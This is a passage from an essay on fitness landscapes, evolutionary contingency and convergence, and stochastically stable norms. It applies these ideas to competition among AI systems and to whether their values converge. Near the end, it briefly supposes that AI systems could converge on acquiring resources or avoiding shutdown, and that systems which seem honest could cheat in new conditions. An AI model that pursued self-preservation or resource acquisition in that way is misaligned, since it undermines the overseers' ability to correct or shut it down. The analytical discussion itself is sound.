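Even a world of many small networks might not work as Wright hoped. Lande considered a species in which groups die out at random and the survivors refill the empty places. A new gene form that is harmful when paired with a different form then takes over the species with a probability equal to its initial share, whatever its other effects on fitness. If AI networks mostly failed for reasons unrelated to their norms, such as a parent company's bankruptcy, a norm that 10% of them used at the start would have about a 10% chance of spreading to all of them.

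## How many peaks fitness landscapes have

Wright and Fisher disagreed about how common fitness peaks are, but neither had measurements. Theorists have since worked out the conditions required for more than one peak, and experimenters have counted the peaks on small parts of real landscapes.

### When two changes reverse each other's effects

A landscape needs at least two genes, each with two forms, for interactions between them to produce a second peak. Here, lowercase letters stand for the original forms and capitals for the new ones.

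| Type | ab | Ab | aB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Changing a to A lowers fitness by 0.05 if the other gene is b, but raises it by 0.15 if the other gene is B. Changing b to B works the same way. Both ab and AB are therefore peaks, and a population at ab can't reach AB through single changes that each raise fitness. Geneticists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, because each change reverses the sign of the other's effect. If only one change reverses the other's effect, there is no second peak. For example, if Ab had a fitness of 1.05, B would still be harmful without A and helpful with it, but A would help in either case. The population could then go from ab to Ab and then to AB.

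Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, proved that a landscape with several peaks must contain at least one reciprocal reversal. Later proofs went further, as Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026) recount in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*: a landscape with K peaks must contain at least K − 1 of them. (If some changes have no effect on fitness at all, the reversal may involve combinations of changes instead of single ones.)

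Poelwijk and colleagues expect such reversals to be widespread, because many molecules work only if they fit each other. In *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis* (2010), Dawid, Kiviet and colleagues studied a bacterial protein that switches genes off by binding to a matching stretch of DNA. They found 19 peaks, and every direct route between peaks passed through combinations of protein and DNA that bound much less effectively. Two AI agents that exchange messages in a shared format face a similar constraint, because changing the format on only one side breaks the connection.

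Reciprocal reversals don't guarantee several peaks, because a third gene can open a path along which fitness always rises. Suppose the table applies when a third gene has the form c, and that with C the fitnesses of ab, Ab, aB and AB are 1.02, 1.04, 1.03 and 1.06. A population can change to C, then to A, then to B, then back to c, with its fitness rising at each step from 1.00 to 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.10. The direct route still crosses a valley, but AB with c is now the only peak. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a landscape with very many genes can have a single peak even if almost every pair of genes shows a reciprocal reversal.

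A population may also start in a valley, like the contractor that checks half its work. In the yeast experiment reported in *Reciprocal sign epistasis between frequently experimentally evolved adaptive mutations* (2011), two mutations each helped the ancestor but were harmful in combination, so the ancestor had a peak on either side.

### Fisher's and Wright's intuitions in one formula

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a model in which the number of peaks can range from one to a vast number. In his NK model, a type has N genes, and its fitness is the sum of N contributions. Each contribution depends on the state of one gene and K others, with a value drawn at random for each combination of states. If K is 0, each gene has one best state regardless of the others, so there is only one peak. If K is N − 1, changing any gene changes every contribution, so neighbouring types have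 unrelated fitness values.

In this fully random case, the expected number of peaks is easy to work out. If each gene has two forms, a type has N neighbours, and it is a peak if it is the fittest of these N + 1 types. All of them are equally likely to be the fittest, so the probability is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N types in total, and the expected number of peaks is therefore

2^N / (N + 1).

| Genes | Types | Chance that a given type is a peak | Expected peaks |
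|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.1% | 93 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.8% | 49,932 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.0% | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, think this result almost settles the old dispute. Fisher suggested in a 1931 letter, which Krug and Oros (2023) discuss in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, that true peaks should be very rare when there are many dimensions. To be a peak, a type with twenty genes must be fitter than all twenty of its neighbours, and most types are less fit than at least one. The third column of the table supports him. But the number of types grows much faster than the chance of being a peak falls, so the number of peaks also grows, and the last column supports Wright. The rarity of peaks does little to keep a population from getting stuck, because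 selection keeps moving it uphill until it reaches one.

Real landscapes are unlikely to be fully random, and the number of peaks depends heavily on which genes interact. If only four of twenty genes interact, completely at random, and the other sixteen act independently, the expected number of peaks is 2⁴/5, or 3.2, compared with 49,932 for a fully random landscape of twenty genes.

Ghafari and colleagues measured interaction by how well the effect of a change on one type predicts its effect on a neighbouring type. The correlation is 1 when effects simply add up and 0 on a fully random landscape. If no group of genes interacts in a special way, this correlation and the number of genes are enough to determine the expected number of peaks. Sorting the genes into separate interacting blocks raises that number slightly. If only a small minority of genes interact, it falls sharply, even when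 the average amount of interaction stays the same. The number of traits an AI system has is therefore a poor predictor of the number of peaks it faces.

### Fewer peaks can give the start more influence

The ten pairs of habits in the earlier example, such as lending and keeping records, produce 1,024 peaks from twenty traits. A fully random landscape with twenty traits has about 49 times as many peaks, but the starting point can matter less there.

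An agent that neither lends nor keeps records faces the same valley whatever its other eighteen traits are. Changing those traits can't open a way around it, so the agent's starting pairs determine exactly which of the 1,024 peaks it reaches. Srivastava and colleagues describe the same effect in the NK model. If K stays small while the number of genes grows, the chance of finding any uphill route between distant types falls to zero, because some reversals hold regardless of the rest of the type. On a fully random landscape, changes elsewhere often open a way around a valley, which is why adaptive basins can be so large and the starting point has less influence.

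### Level routes around the valleys

The evolutionary theorist Sergey Gavrilets proposed that populations may seldom need to cross valleys. If a type has thousands of neighbours, some of them will probably be nearly equal to it in fitness, and so will some of their neighbours. These types can form a network that extends across the whole landscape, like high ground dotted with holes. A population can drift along the network without losing fitness until it is next to a fitter type.

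Such a network forms once the average type on it has more than one neighbour that also belongs to it. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) applies this rule to proteins, which typically have about a thousand neighbours, so a large network should exist if more than about one in a thousand proteins works. If each type had only twenty neighbours, more than one in twenty types would need to be about equally fit. *Holey Fitness Landscapes*, an article from the evolution research centre BEACON, cautions that the theory predicts these networks only in landscapes with very many dimensions, so pictures of two-dimensional landscapes can't test it.

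A level route may be longer than a direct one. *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (2013) gives an example in which a population can reach its target by two mutations, through a type with a fitness of 0.7, or by four mutations that keep its fitness at 1. Level ground can also delay a population for a long time. In a computer model that Srivastava and colleagues describe of how body shapes develop, 32% of simulated populations had not reached a peak after a million steps.

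The routes also have to be almost perfectly level. Selection outweighs drift at much smaller fitness differences in large populations, so it may stop a large population from drifting across a network that a small one could cross. Software probably has many level routes, since developers can rewrite a program's internals without customers noticing. But a change in values or norms that affects how an agent trades would be level only if it left the agent's earnings almost unchanged.

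Where such networks exist, they weaken the influence of the starting point but don't necessarily lead to the best outcome. In a simulation of RNA molecules, populations often first found a shape that many sequences could produce and settled on it, even though a fitter but rarer shape was also within reach.

### Peaks on measured landscapes

Weinreich and colleagues began the recent wave of measurements in 2006 with a gene that protects bacteria against an antibiotic. Five mutations separated a weak version of the enzyme it encodes from a highly effective one. The researchers made all 32 combinations and measured the resistance each gave. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increased at every step in only 18 of them.

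A later study of the virus that causes COVID-19 covered the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original strain from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. These can occur in about 1.3 trillion orders, and in none of them did every step make the protein bind more strongly to human cells. Omicron still evolved, and Pahujani and Krug report the researchers' explanation that its advantage came from evading the immune system, so binding strength was the wrong measure of fitness. A landscape may therefore appear to have a valley only because researchers measured one component of fitness. The same could happen with AI systems if, for example, someone measured their speed but customers chose them for reliability.

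*Mutation choice biases the structure of empirical fitness landscapes* (Brooks, Desai and Carlson, 2026) identifies a bias in the opposite direction. Both of these experiments used mutations that had accumulated on the way to a successful type. In most of the paper's model landscapes, choosing mutations this way gave fewer peaks and more uphill routes than choosing them at random, since mutations that evolution has already combined are likely to work well together.

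Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, avoided this problem by making almost all of the 262,144 possible variants of a stretch of DNA nine letters long, with four options for each letter. The stretch is in the gene for DHFR, an essential enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli* that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The researchers grew bacteria carrying the different variants together in trimethoprim, and calculated each variant's fitness from how common it was before and after.

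Most variants barely worked, so Papkou and colleagues analysed a connected region of 135,178 working variants and their neighbours. It had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the ordinary gene and only 74 (14%) were high. They simulated a million populations, each of which started at a random variant and moved uphill until it reached a peak, and 76.5% of them reached a high one. A typical high peak could be reached from 69% of the variants in the region, while a typical low peak could be reached from only 28 variants.

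To test the effect of the starting point, the researchers also ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 variants. From 21% of these starts, no population reached a high peak. From the others, populations with the same start typically spread over about thirty different high peaks, and on average only 36% of them reached the most common one. On this landscape, the starting point considerably affects whether a population reaches a high peak, but it is a poor predictor of which one.

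### Whether the result is general

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the DHFR analysis and extended it to five other landscapes. For comparison, they made each landscape fully random by shuffling the fitness values among its variants, then counted the peaks again.

| Landscape | Variants | Peaks | Peaks compared with the shuffled landscape |
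|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* DHFR gene, all measured variants | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| *E. coli* DHFR gene, connected region only | 135,178 | 514 | 9% |
| *E. coli* DNA that affects how much protein a gene makes | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
| Yeast transfer RNA | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| Omicron spike protein | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
| Streptococcus antibody-binding protein | 149,362 | 182 | 9% |

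Every landscape has several peaks but far fewer than its shuffled version. Omicron has the lowest figure, perhaps partly because of the bias that Brooks and colleagues describe. The two DHFR rows come from the same experiment, but one has eight times as many peaks, only because it includes the variants that barely work and have no working neighbours. The share of simulated populations that reached the highest 14% of peaks changed much less, from 76.4% in the connected region to 69.1% on the full landscape.

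This proportion ranged from 32.4% to 96.9% across the six landscapes, compared with about 25% on fully random landscapes. The DHFR result is therefore not a general rule, and on some landscapes populations did only slightly better than they would if fitness were random. Li and Zhang found that higher peaks had larger basins on every landscape they examined, but this wasn't enough to ensure that most populations reached a high peak. The yeast landscape has only 85 peaks, but its populations reached the highest ones relatively seldom.

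The number of peaks gives some indication of how often populations reach high peaks when other things are equal. When Li and Zhang increased K from 0 to 8 in NK landscapes with nine positions, the proportion of populations reaching the highest 14% of peaks generally fell, from 100% to 24.8%. The number of peaks is much less reliable for comparing landscapes of different kinds.

Newer measurements show how wide the range is. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied the short DNA sequences where three gene-regulating proteins bind. They measured more than 30,000 sequences for each protein, and each landscape had more than 2,000 peaks. Only about 10% of simulated populations reached a peak with strong binding, although this was significantly more than on comparable random landscapes. The standard for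 strong binding was high, because a sequence had to outperform a natural one that already worked very well. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* describes an earlier landscape of this kind, in which some high peaks were accessible from more than half of the 15,673 sequences and others from only one.

All these experiments cover a few positions in a gene, a protein or a piece of DNA, and rest on the assumption that a type's fitness doesn't depend on its competitors, so we can't infer from them how many peaks AI systems face. But they are a good reason to distrust any argument for a lasting influence of the starting point that is based only on a large number of peaks.

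### Basins, heights and differences

Srivastava and colleagues propose replacing the count with a measure of where populations end up. They multiply each peak's height, as a fraction of the highest peak's, by the probability that a population reaches it. They add up the results and subtract the total from 1. In the market with two hills, the peaks have heights of 4 and 6, and a contractor with a random start has an even chance of reaching either. The measure is therefore

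1 − (½ × 4/6 + ½ × 1) ≈ 0.17.

On average, contractors end up 17% less fit than they would be on the higher peak. Srivastava and colleagues calculated this average shortfall for several kinds of model landscape and found that, for most of them, it was only weakly related to the number of peaks.

This is a good measure of how much fitness populations lose by getting stuck, but not of how much the starting point matters. If both hills had a height of 6, the measure would be zero, but the start would still determine whether contractors checked two tenths or eight tenths of their work. A more direct test compares populations that share a start with populations that don't. In the two-hill market, two contractors with the same random start reach the same peak about 95% of the time, and two with independent random starts do so 50% of the time. If the two figures were equal, the start would have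 no influence on the outcome, no matter how many peaks there were.

The types on different peaks may also be alike in some ways and different in others. All 74 high DHFR peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at a key position in the enzyme, so there is almost a single high outcome at that position, while the two positions beside it vary. Differences elsewhere may not affect fitness much until conditions change. For example, some of the high variants also resist a chemically modified version of the antibiotic, but a variant on one of the peaks has a mutation that gives no such protection.

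People who care about one trait of AI systems, such as honesty, would therefore need to know whether that trait differs between the peaks that competition can reach. If systems deal honestly at all of these peaks, the starting point could determine everything else about them without affecting their honesty. But even with only two peaks, the starting point matters a great deal if both have large, separate basins and systems deal honestly at only one.

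## Contingency and convergence in the history of life

The history of life provides much more evidence than the measured landscapes, because very different lineages have faced similar problems for millions of years. If selection usually leads these lineages to the same solutions, the starting point may matter little even on a rugged landscape.

### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again from a distant point. His main example was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed with animals from more than 500 million years ago. Only a few of their body plans survived, and Gould thought the survivors might have been lucky. One of them was *Pikaia*, a small animal that may have been an ancestor of all vertebrates. If it had died out, there might have been no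 fish, birds or people. Blount, Lenski and Losos recount in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould doubted anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again in a million replays.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist who studied these fossils, replied that evolution can take many routes but leads to few outcomes. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (2026), he compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Plants have evolved water-saving forms of photosynthesis many times, almost always in dry regions. Several unrelated plants in waterlogged, poor soils have evolved pitchers that trap animals. *Evolution: Like Any Other Science It Is Predictable* (Conway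 Morris, 2010) adds that bacteria and archaea, two very distantly related groups of microbes, each evolved a motor that drives a whip-like tail.

### Chance and dependence on the past

Gould never defined contingency formally. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two different claims in Gould's work. One is that evolution is unpredictable, so the same ancestors in the same environment can have different descendants, depending on which mutations happen to arise and in what order. The other is that outcomes depend causally on earlier states, so different ancestors have different descendants even in the same environment.

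Beatty uses a marble at the bottom of a bowl to illustrate the idea that the second claim denies. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. Gould thought evolution was different because ancestors limit the variation that selection can work with. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales still have small pelvic bones inherited from four-legged ancestors.

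The argument about starting conditions requires that outcomes depend causally on those conditions, not just that they be unpredictable. If every population of AI systems had a 50% chance of ending up honest whatever its initial values, the outcome would be unpredictable, but nobody could improve the odds by choosing better initial values. In the two-hill market, unpredictability sometimes leads two contractors with the same start to different hills, and causal dependence makes this more common among contractors with different starts.

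However, chance can turn into causal dependence when an accident in one period becomes a starting condition for the next. Beatty notes that two populations may at first differ only in the order of their mutations, but that these differences can build up until selection has quite different variations to act on in each population.

In some passages, Gould replays the tape from an identical starting point, and in others he changes a minor early event first. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty argues that Gould needed the identical version, because the altered one needs a small miracle to make the change and hides the role of luck. Blount and colleagues think Gould more often had the altered version in mind. The altered version is the useful one for anyone choosing the values of AI systems, and it requires no miracle in that case because developers can make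 the change themselves.

Both kinds of contingency depend on the shape of the landscape. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if the effects of mutations simply add up, later changes don't depend on earlier ones, and there is no meaningful contingency. In *The Topography of Historical Contingency* (2012), Robert Inkpen and Derek Turner describe history itself as a landscape in which some regions are contingent and others close to inevitable. In their account, how contingent an outcome is can change over time and depends on the scale at which it is described. Gould and Conway Morris could therefore each be right about different traits, or about the same trait at different times.

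Blount and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circular reasoning here. Biologists often infer from the divergence of populations that their fitness landscape is rugged, so they can't then use its ruggedness as independent evidence for why the populations diverged.

### Twelve populations from one ancestor

Biologists have since run small versions of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could run. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

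Over more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations evolved much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Useful mutations appeared in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position within a gene. Only half of the populations evolved a much higher mutation rate, and separate lineages came to coexist in about three quarters of the twelve, according to *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026).

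The populations' similar fitness is weaker evidence for a single outcome than it looks. According to the LTEE project's website, the similarity may not be surprising, because fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes. Two populations can be equally fit for different reasons. Most of the populations have very similar fitness, but small differences have persisted, which Blount and colleagues interpret as a sign that the populations are climbing different peaks. This is plausible but hard to confirm while fitness is still rising. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which fitness kept rising for 50,000 generations without approaching a maximum.

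The broth contains about twelve molecules of citrate for each molecule of glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to use the citrate, which no other population has done. Their descendants became better at using it, and the population grew several times larger.

The change might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. The ability evolved again only in populations founded by bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and even then rarely, so something in the population's history had made it more likely.

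Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, inserted the first citrate mutation into bacteria from earlier generations. To their surprise, the mutation probably raised the original ancestor's fitness by about 1%, compared with a little over 2% in the bacteria in which it later succeeded. It was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the period in between, and lowered fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11.

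The path to citrate was therefore slightly uphill at the start, then downhill for many strains, and later uphill again. At first, competition blocked this path because other mutations gave much larger advantages on glucose. If one mutant has an advantage of 1% per generation and an equally common rival has 10%, the rival is about 5,000 times as common after 100 generations. Adaptation to glucose then made the citrate mutation harmful in many strains. A slightly better type could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had restored the citrate mutation's benefit and the pace of improvement had slowed. Inkpen and Turner describe contingency that changes over time, and this is a good example of it.

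The twelve populations began identical, so chance, rather than their starting conditions, explains why only one of them uses citrate. But the replays also show that the outcome depended on earlier changes, since bacteria from generation 20,000 and later had a chance of evolving citrate use that their ancestors lacked. The experiment can't show whether the difference between the populations is permanent. The other eleven might still evolve the ability to use citrate, just as a population on a single-peaked landscape may take a very long time to reach the peak.

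In another of the twelve populations, the lineage that eventually won was at first less fit than the one that died out. Researchers revived four closely related clones from that early stage and replayed their evolution. The eventual winners beat their rivals because they were more likely to produce very useful mutations, which was due to an interaction between mutations in two genes. This is a real case of what Harris's lineage exponent measures, the success of all of a type's descendants rather than its immediate fitness.

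### Different histories in the same environment

An experiment has to begin with populations that differ to measure the effect of the starting point. Travisano, Mongold and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995). They took one clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and founded three new populations from each clone, for a total of 36. The new populations evolved for 1,000 generations in broth that contained the sugar maltose instead of glucose.

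The design separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history, as an invented example shows. Suppose clone X starts with a fitness of 0.70 on maltose and clone Y with 1.10. X's three populations end at 1.28, 1.30 and 1.32, and Y's at 1.29, 1.31 and 1.33. The rise in average fitness, from 0.90 to about 1.31, reflects adaptation. The variation among populations from the same clone comes from chance. The difference between the clones' averages reflects history, and it falls from 0.40 to 0.01.

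Fitness in the real experiment behaved much like this. The clones varied greatly at first, but their descendants quickly converged. Travisano and colleagues also measured cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness, and found that history and chance influenced it much more strongly. This fits the view that starting values last when competition hardly acts on them, though a thousand generations is too short to show whether weak selection would eventually remove the remaining differences in cell size.

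Other experiments have produced broadly similar results. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species and found that fitness tends to converge more than the underlying traits and genes. In one study, adaptation mostly erased the effects of history in 230 yeast strains from a cross between two very different parents. In another, two closely related viruses kept very different capacities for further adaptation because earlier evolution had left them in different parts of the fitness landscape. Selection is less able to make populations converge if they have been apart for longer or have adapted to less similar environments.

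In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of much older differences between starting points. They reconstructed ancestral proteins from the BCL-2 family, which helps control whether animal cells live or die, and evolved them in the laboratory until they bound to particular partners, as their relatives had done during animal evolution. They measured the effect of chance by repeating the process from the same ancestor, and the effect of the starting point by comparing ancestors. Over long periods, differences between ancestors came to cause more of the variation in results than chance did. Proteins that started from distant points on the family tree acquired almost none of the same mutations under the same selection.

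Xie and colleagues selected proteins for their ability to bind, so the proteins' success at binding is little evidence that the starting point was unimportant. The starting point influenced how they bound. A market may similarly reward AI systems for what they do, regardless of how they do it. These hidden differences can matter later. Blount and colleagues note that bacterial populations with nearly equal fitness in their usual broth often perform quite differently on other food. Likewise, two AI systems that behave equally honestly under present conditions could behave differently when they encounter a new kind of opportunity to cheat.

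Even when history matters, its effects may be hard to control. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that fitness depended on both distant ancestry and recent adaptation, but that only recent history produced predictable patterns. Developers might similarly know that initial values affect the outcome without knowing which values to choose.

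### Lizards on four islands

The best-known natural version of these experiments involves *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, the four largest islands of the Caribbean. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues studied how the lizards diversified on each island. Every island has a species with short legs and large toe pads that creeps along twigs, and another with long legs that runs on tree trunks and the ground. Researchers measured how fast lizards ran along rods of different widths when chased, and confirmed that the body types suit their habitats.

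No species lives on more than one of the islands, and family trees indicate that the types evolved separately on each. *Patterns, Mechanisms and Genetics of Speciation in Reptiles and Amphibians* reports about 140 Caribbean species and six types, most of which evolved on all four islands. The lizards are strong evidence against Gould, because selection produced much the same set of types on each island from different ancestors.

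An alternative explanation is that lizards grow into a shape that suits their surroundings, without selection producing it each time. Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton of Greater Antillean Anolis lizards*, measured the skeletons of 95 species and confirmed that the types had diverged in similar directions on different islands. But the effect of habitat on growth differed between species and didn't consistently help the lizards move, so this is a poor explanation for the convergence.

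Mainland species appear to have a different relationship between body shape and habitat than island species, according to *Evolution of the locomotor skeleton in Anolis lizards reflects the interplay between ecological opportunity and phylogenetic inertia*. The parts of the limb skeleton also evolve together in a different way on the islands than in the original mainland group. Some island lizards later returned to the mainland, and their descendants share the island pattern. Outwardly similar types could therefore evolve repeatedly on the islands while the way their limb parts evolved together continued to reflect ancestry.

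### What a count of convergences leaves out

Conway Morris and others have compiled long lists of convergences, but these lists are hard to turn into a measure of how repeatable evolution is. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores that include cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. Nobody knows how many other lineages were in the same situation and never evolved them, so sabre teeth could have been nearly inevitable (five lineages out of six) or a rare accident (five out of five hundred).

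The number of convergences biologists count also depends on how coarsely they describe a trait. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings have different structures and work in different ways. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both extract grubs from wood, but the woodpecker uses a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. Biologists would record a convergence here if they considered only what the animals eat, but not if they compared their anatomy.

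Shared ancestry is a further problem, because close relatives often evolve the same trait from similar inherited genes and ways of developing. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that similar traits in separate species have often come from independent mutations in the same genes. This makes evolution more predictable, but the predictability may depend on an ancestor that could have been different. Repetition and contingency can also occur together. If mutation B helps only after mutation A, and A arises in every population, B depends on history but is still almost certain. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) reports this combination of extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in starving bacteria.

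Those who doubt convergence point to types of organism that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus. Some supporters of convergence expect life on Earth-like planets to look much like life here, but Blount and colleagues answer that life in New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats, already looks very different from life elsewhere on Earth. Flightless parrots, giant eagles and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground evolved there.

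Lists of convergences omit cases where convergence failed to occur, and counts of unique traits can also mislead, because they omit repeated origins that left no known trace. Geerat Vermeij's *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006) compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique with 55 that had evolved more than once, and found that the supposedly unique ones were significantly older. Early evolution may have been less repeatable, but evidence of other origins may also have been lost. If an innovation evolved five more times in lineages that later died out, and each had a 10% chance of leaving a recognisable trace, the probability that none did would be 59%.

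Human-like intelligence is the most disputed unique trait. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that its evolution probably required several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. A step that takes 50 billion years on average has less than a 10% chance of happening within five billion. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose instead that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface became suitable only in stages, for example as oxygen increased. A step may look unique because other lineages that took it died out, or because the first to succeed changed conditions so that others couldn't follow.

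Their model still needs testing, but it weakens the inference from "it happened once" to "it was unlikely". It also separates the question of whether a role will be filled from the question of which lineage will fill it. If the first lineage to fill a role keeps others out, competition may make the answer to the first question almost certain while early events decide the second. Similarly, we might confidently predict that some AI system will come to manage most trade, but not whose values it will have.

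### Convergence in abilities and convergence in values

Some alignment researchers hope to use convergent evolution to predict what advanced AI will be like. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both have to move quickly through water. Someone who knew nothing about water could learn a little about it by comparing the two. Similarly, if unrelated lineages repeatedly evolved intelligence or goal-directed behaviour, this might reveal pressures that also act on AI. But these researchers point out that every convergence depends on some earlier condition, such as the backbone that sharks and dolphins share, and that AI may lie outside the relevant basin of attraction.

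The argument from convergence applies better to abilities than to values. A streamlined body helps an animal swim fast, whatever its reason for swimming. Dolphins and sharks both have one, but dolphins nurse their young while most sharks leave theirs to fend for themselves. Good memory and planning are similarly useful for almost any aim. We would expect AI systems to converge on such abilities if they were all heading for a single outcome, but we would also expect it under the strategy-stealing assumption, because systems with different values would copy the same successful methods. Convergence in abilities is therefore very weak evidence about whether their values will converge.

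As in the fish-farm example, a value spreads from every starting point only if it is an advantage whatever the mix of types in the population. Acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown may meet this condition, since both help with many other aims. But honesty, like tit-for-tat, may be an advantage only when enough others already practice it. If several animal species evolved cooperation independently, that would show that the range of starting points leading to cooperation is easy to enter under the conditions those species faced, but not whether AI systems start within it.

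Similar values among present AI systems wouldn't be good evidence of convergence either. Hoofed animals are widespread, but many inherited their hooves from a common ancestor. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and developers copy each other's methods. If most models are polite and say they value honesty, they may have inherited these traits from a common source.

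This common inheritance may also make competition among AI systems look more predictable than it is. Blount and colleagues found that closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways, and that different outcomes become more likely as histories diverge. If ten closely related AI systems competed in ten separate markets and developed the same norms in all of them, their shared starting point might be the reason. A better test would start with systems that differ greatly in training and values, run several copies of each under the same rules, and check whether the differences between systems shrink to the size of the differences between copies of the same system.

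## How long a population stays in one equilibrium when fitness depends on others

Most of the evidence from genes and fossils concerns traits whose value depends fairly little on how many others have them. The value of a norm does depend on how many others follow it, and in the two-norm example selection alone never carries a population across the 0.4 threshold. But agents also make mistakes, try things out and receive faulty updates. If enough of them happen to switch at once, the population moves into the other basin, so a population that starts on norm B stays there only until such a switch occurs.

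### Ten agents and a 1% switch rate

Suppose ten agents all use B. In each period, every agent has a 1% chance of switching norms at random. The agents then reconsider one at a time, in random order, and each picks the norm that would earn more against the other nine.

If one, two or three agents switch to A, they soon switch back. With four on A, the outcome depends on which agent reconsiders first. An agent on B faces four agents on A and five on B, so it would earn 12 in total with A and 10 with B, and it moves to A. An agent on A faces three on A and six on B, so it would earn 9 with A and 12 with B, and it moves to B. The rest of the population then follows. Six of the ten agents are on B, so the whole population ends up on A 60% of the time.

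Leaving B therefore takes four random switches in the same period, and leaving A takes six. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives the general formulas for N agents and a threshold q as (N − 1)q and (N − 1)(1 − q), each rounded up. Here the values before rounding are 3.6 and 5.4.

Four particular agents switch together with probability 0.01⁴, which suggests a wait of about 10⁸ periods, or 10¹² for six agents. But there are 210 ways to choose either four or six agents out of ten, so the average waits are shorter, at about 830,000 and 12 billion periods. If a period is an hour, the population stays on B for an average of 94 years and on A for 1.4 million years. In the long run, it spends more than 99.99% of its time on A, wherever it began.

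With a thousand agents, the population leaves B only if 400 of them switch simultaneously, which takes about 10⁵¹² periods on average. A will still prevail in the long run, but the wait is longer than any market will last.

### The norm that is hardest to leave

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) and Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), analysed models of this kind. Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, a population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time over the long run. Game theorists call that equilibrium stochastically stable. With two norms, the stochastically stable equilibrium has the larger basin, and it is also the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to use either norm.

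The norm a population keeps longest need not be the one that earns its members the most. Suppose agents that deliver on credit earn 3 from each other but nothing from agents that insist on payment in advance, who earn 2 from everyone. Credit does as well as advance payment only if at least two thirds of the population uses it. Among ten agents, six random switches can establish credit and three can destroy it, so the population spends nearly all its time on advance payment, where each agent earns 2 instead of 3.

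Weidenholzer reports two objections to such predictions. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that the predictions depend on mistakes being equally common under every norm. Suppose the ten agents switch at random 1% of the time when all use A, but only 0.01% of the time when all use B. Leaving A still has odds of around 10⁻¹², but leaving B now has odds of around 10⁻¹⁶, so B becomes the long-run outcome. One might expect the opposite pattern, in which agents experiment more when they earn less, which would favour the better norm.

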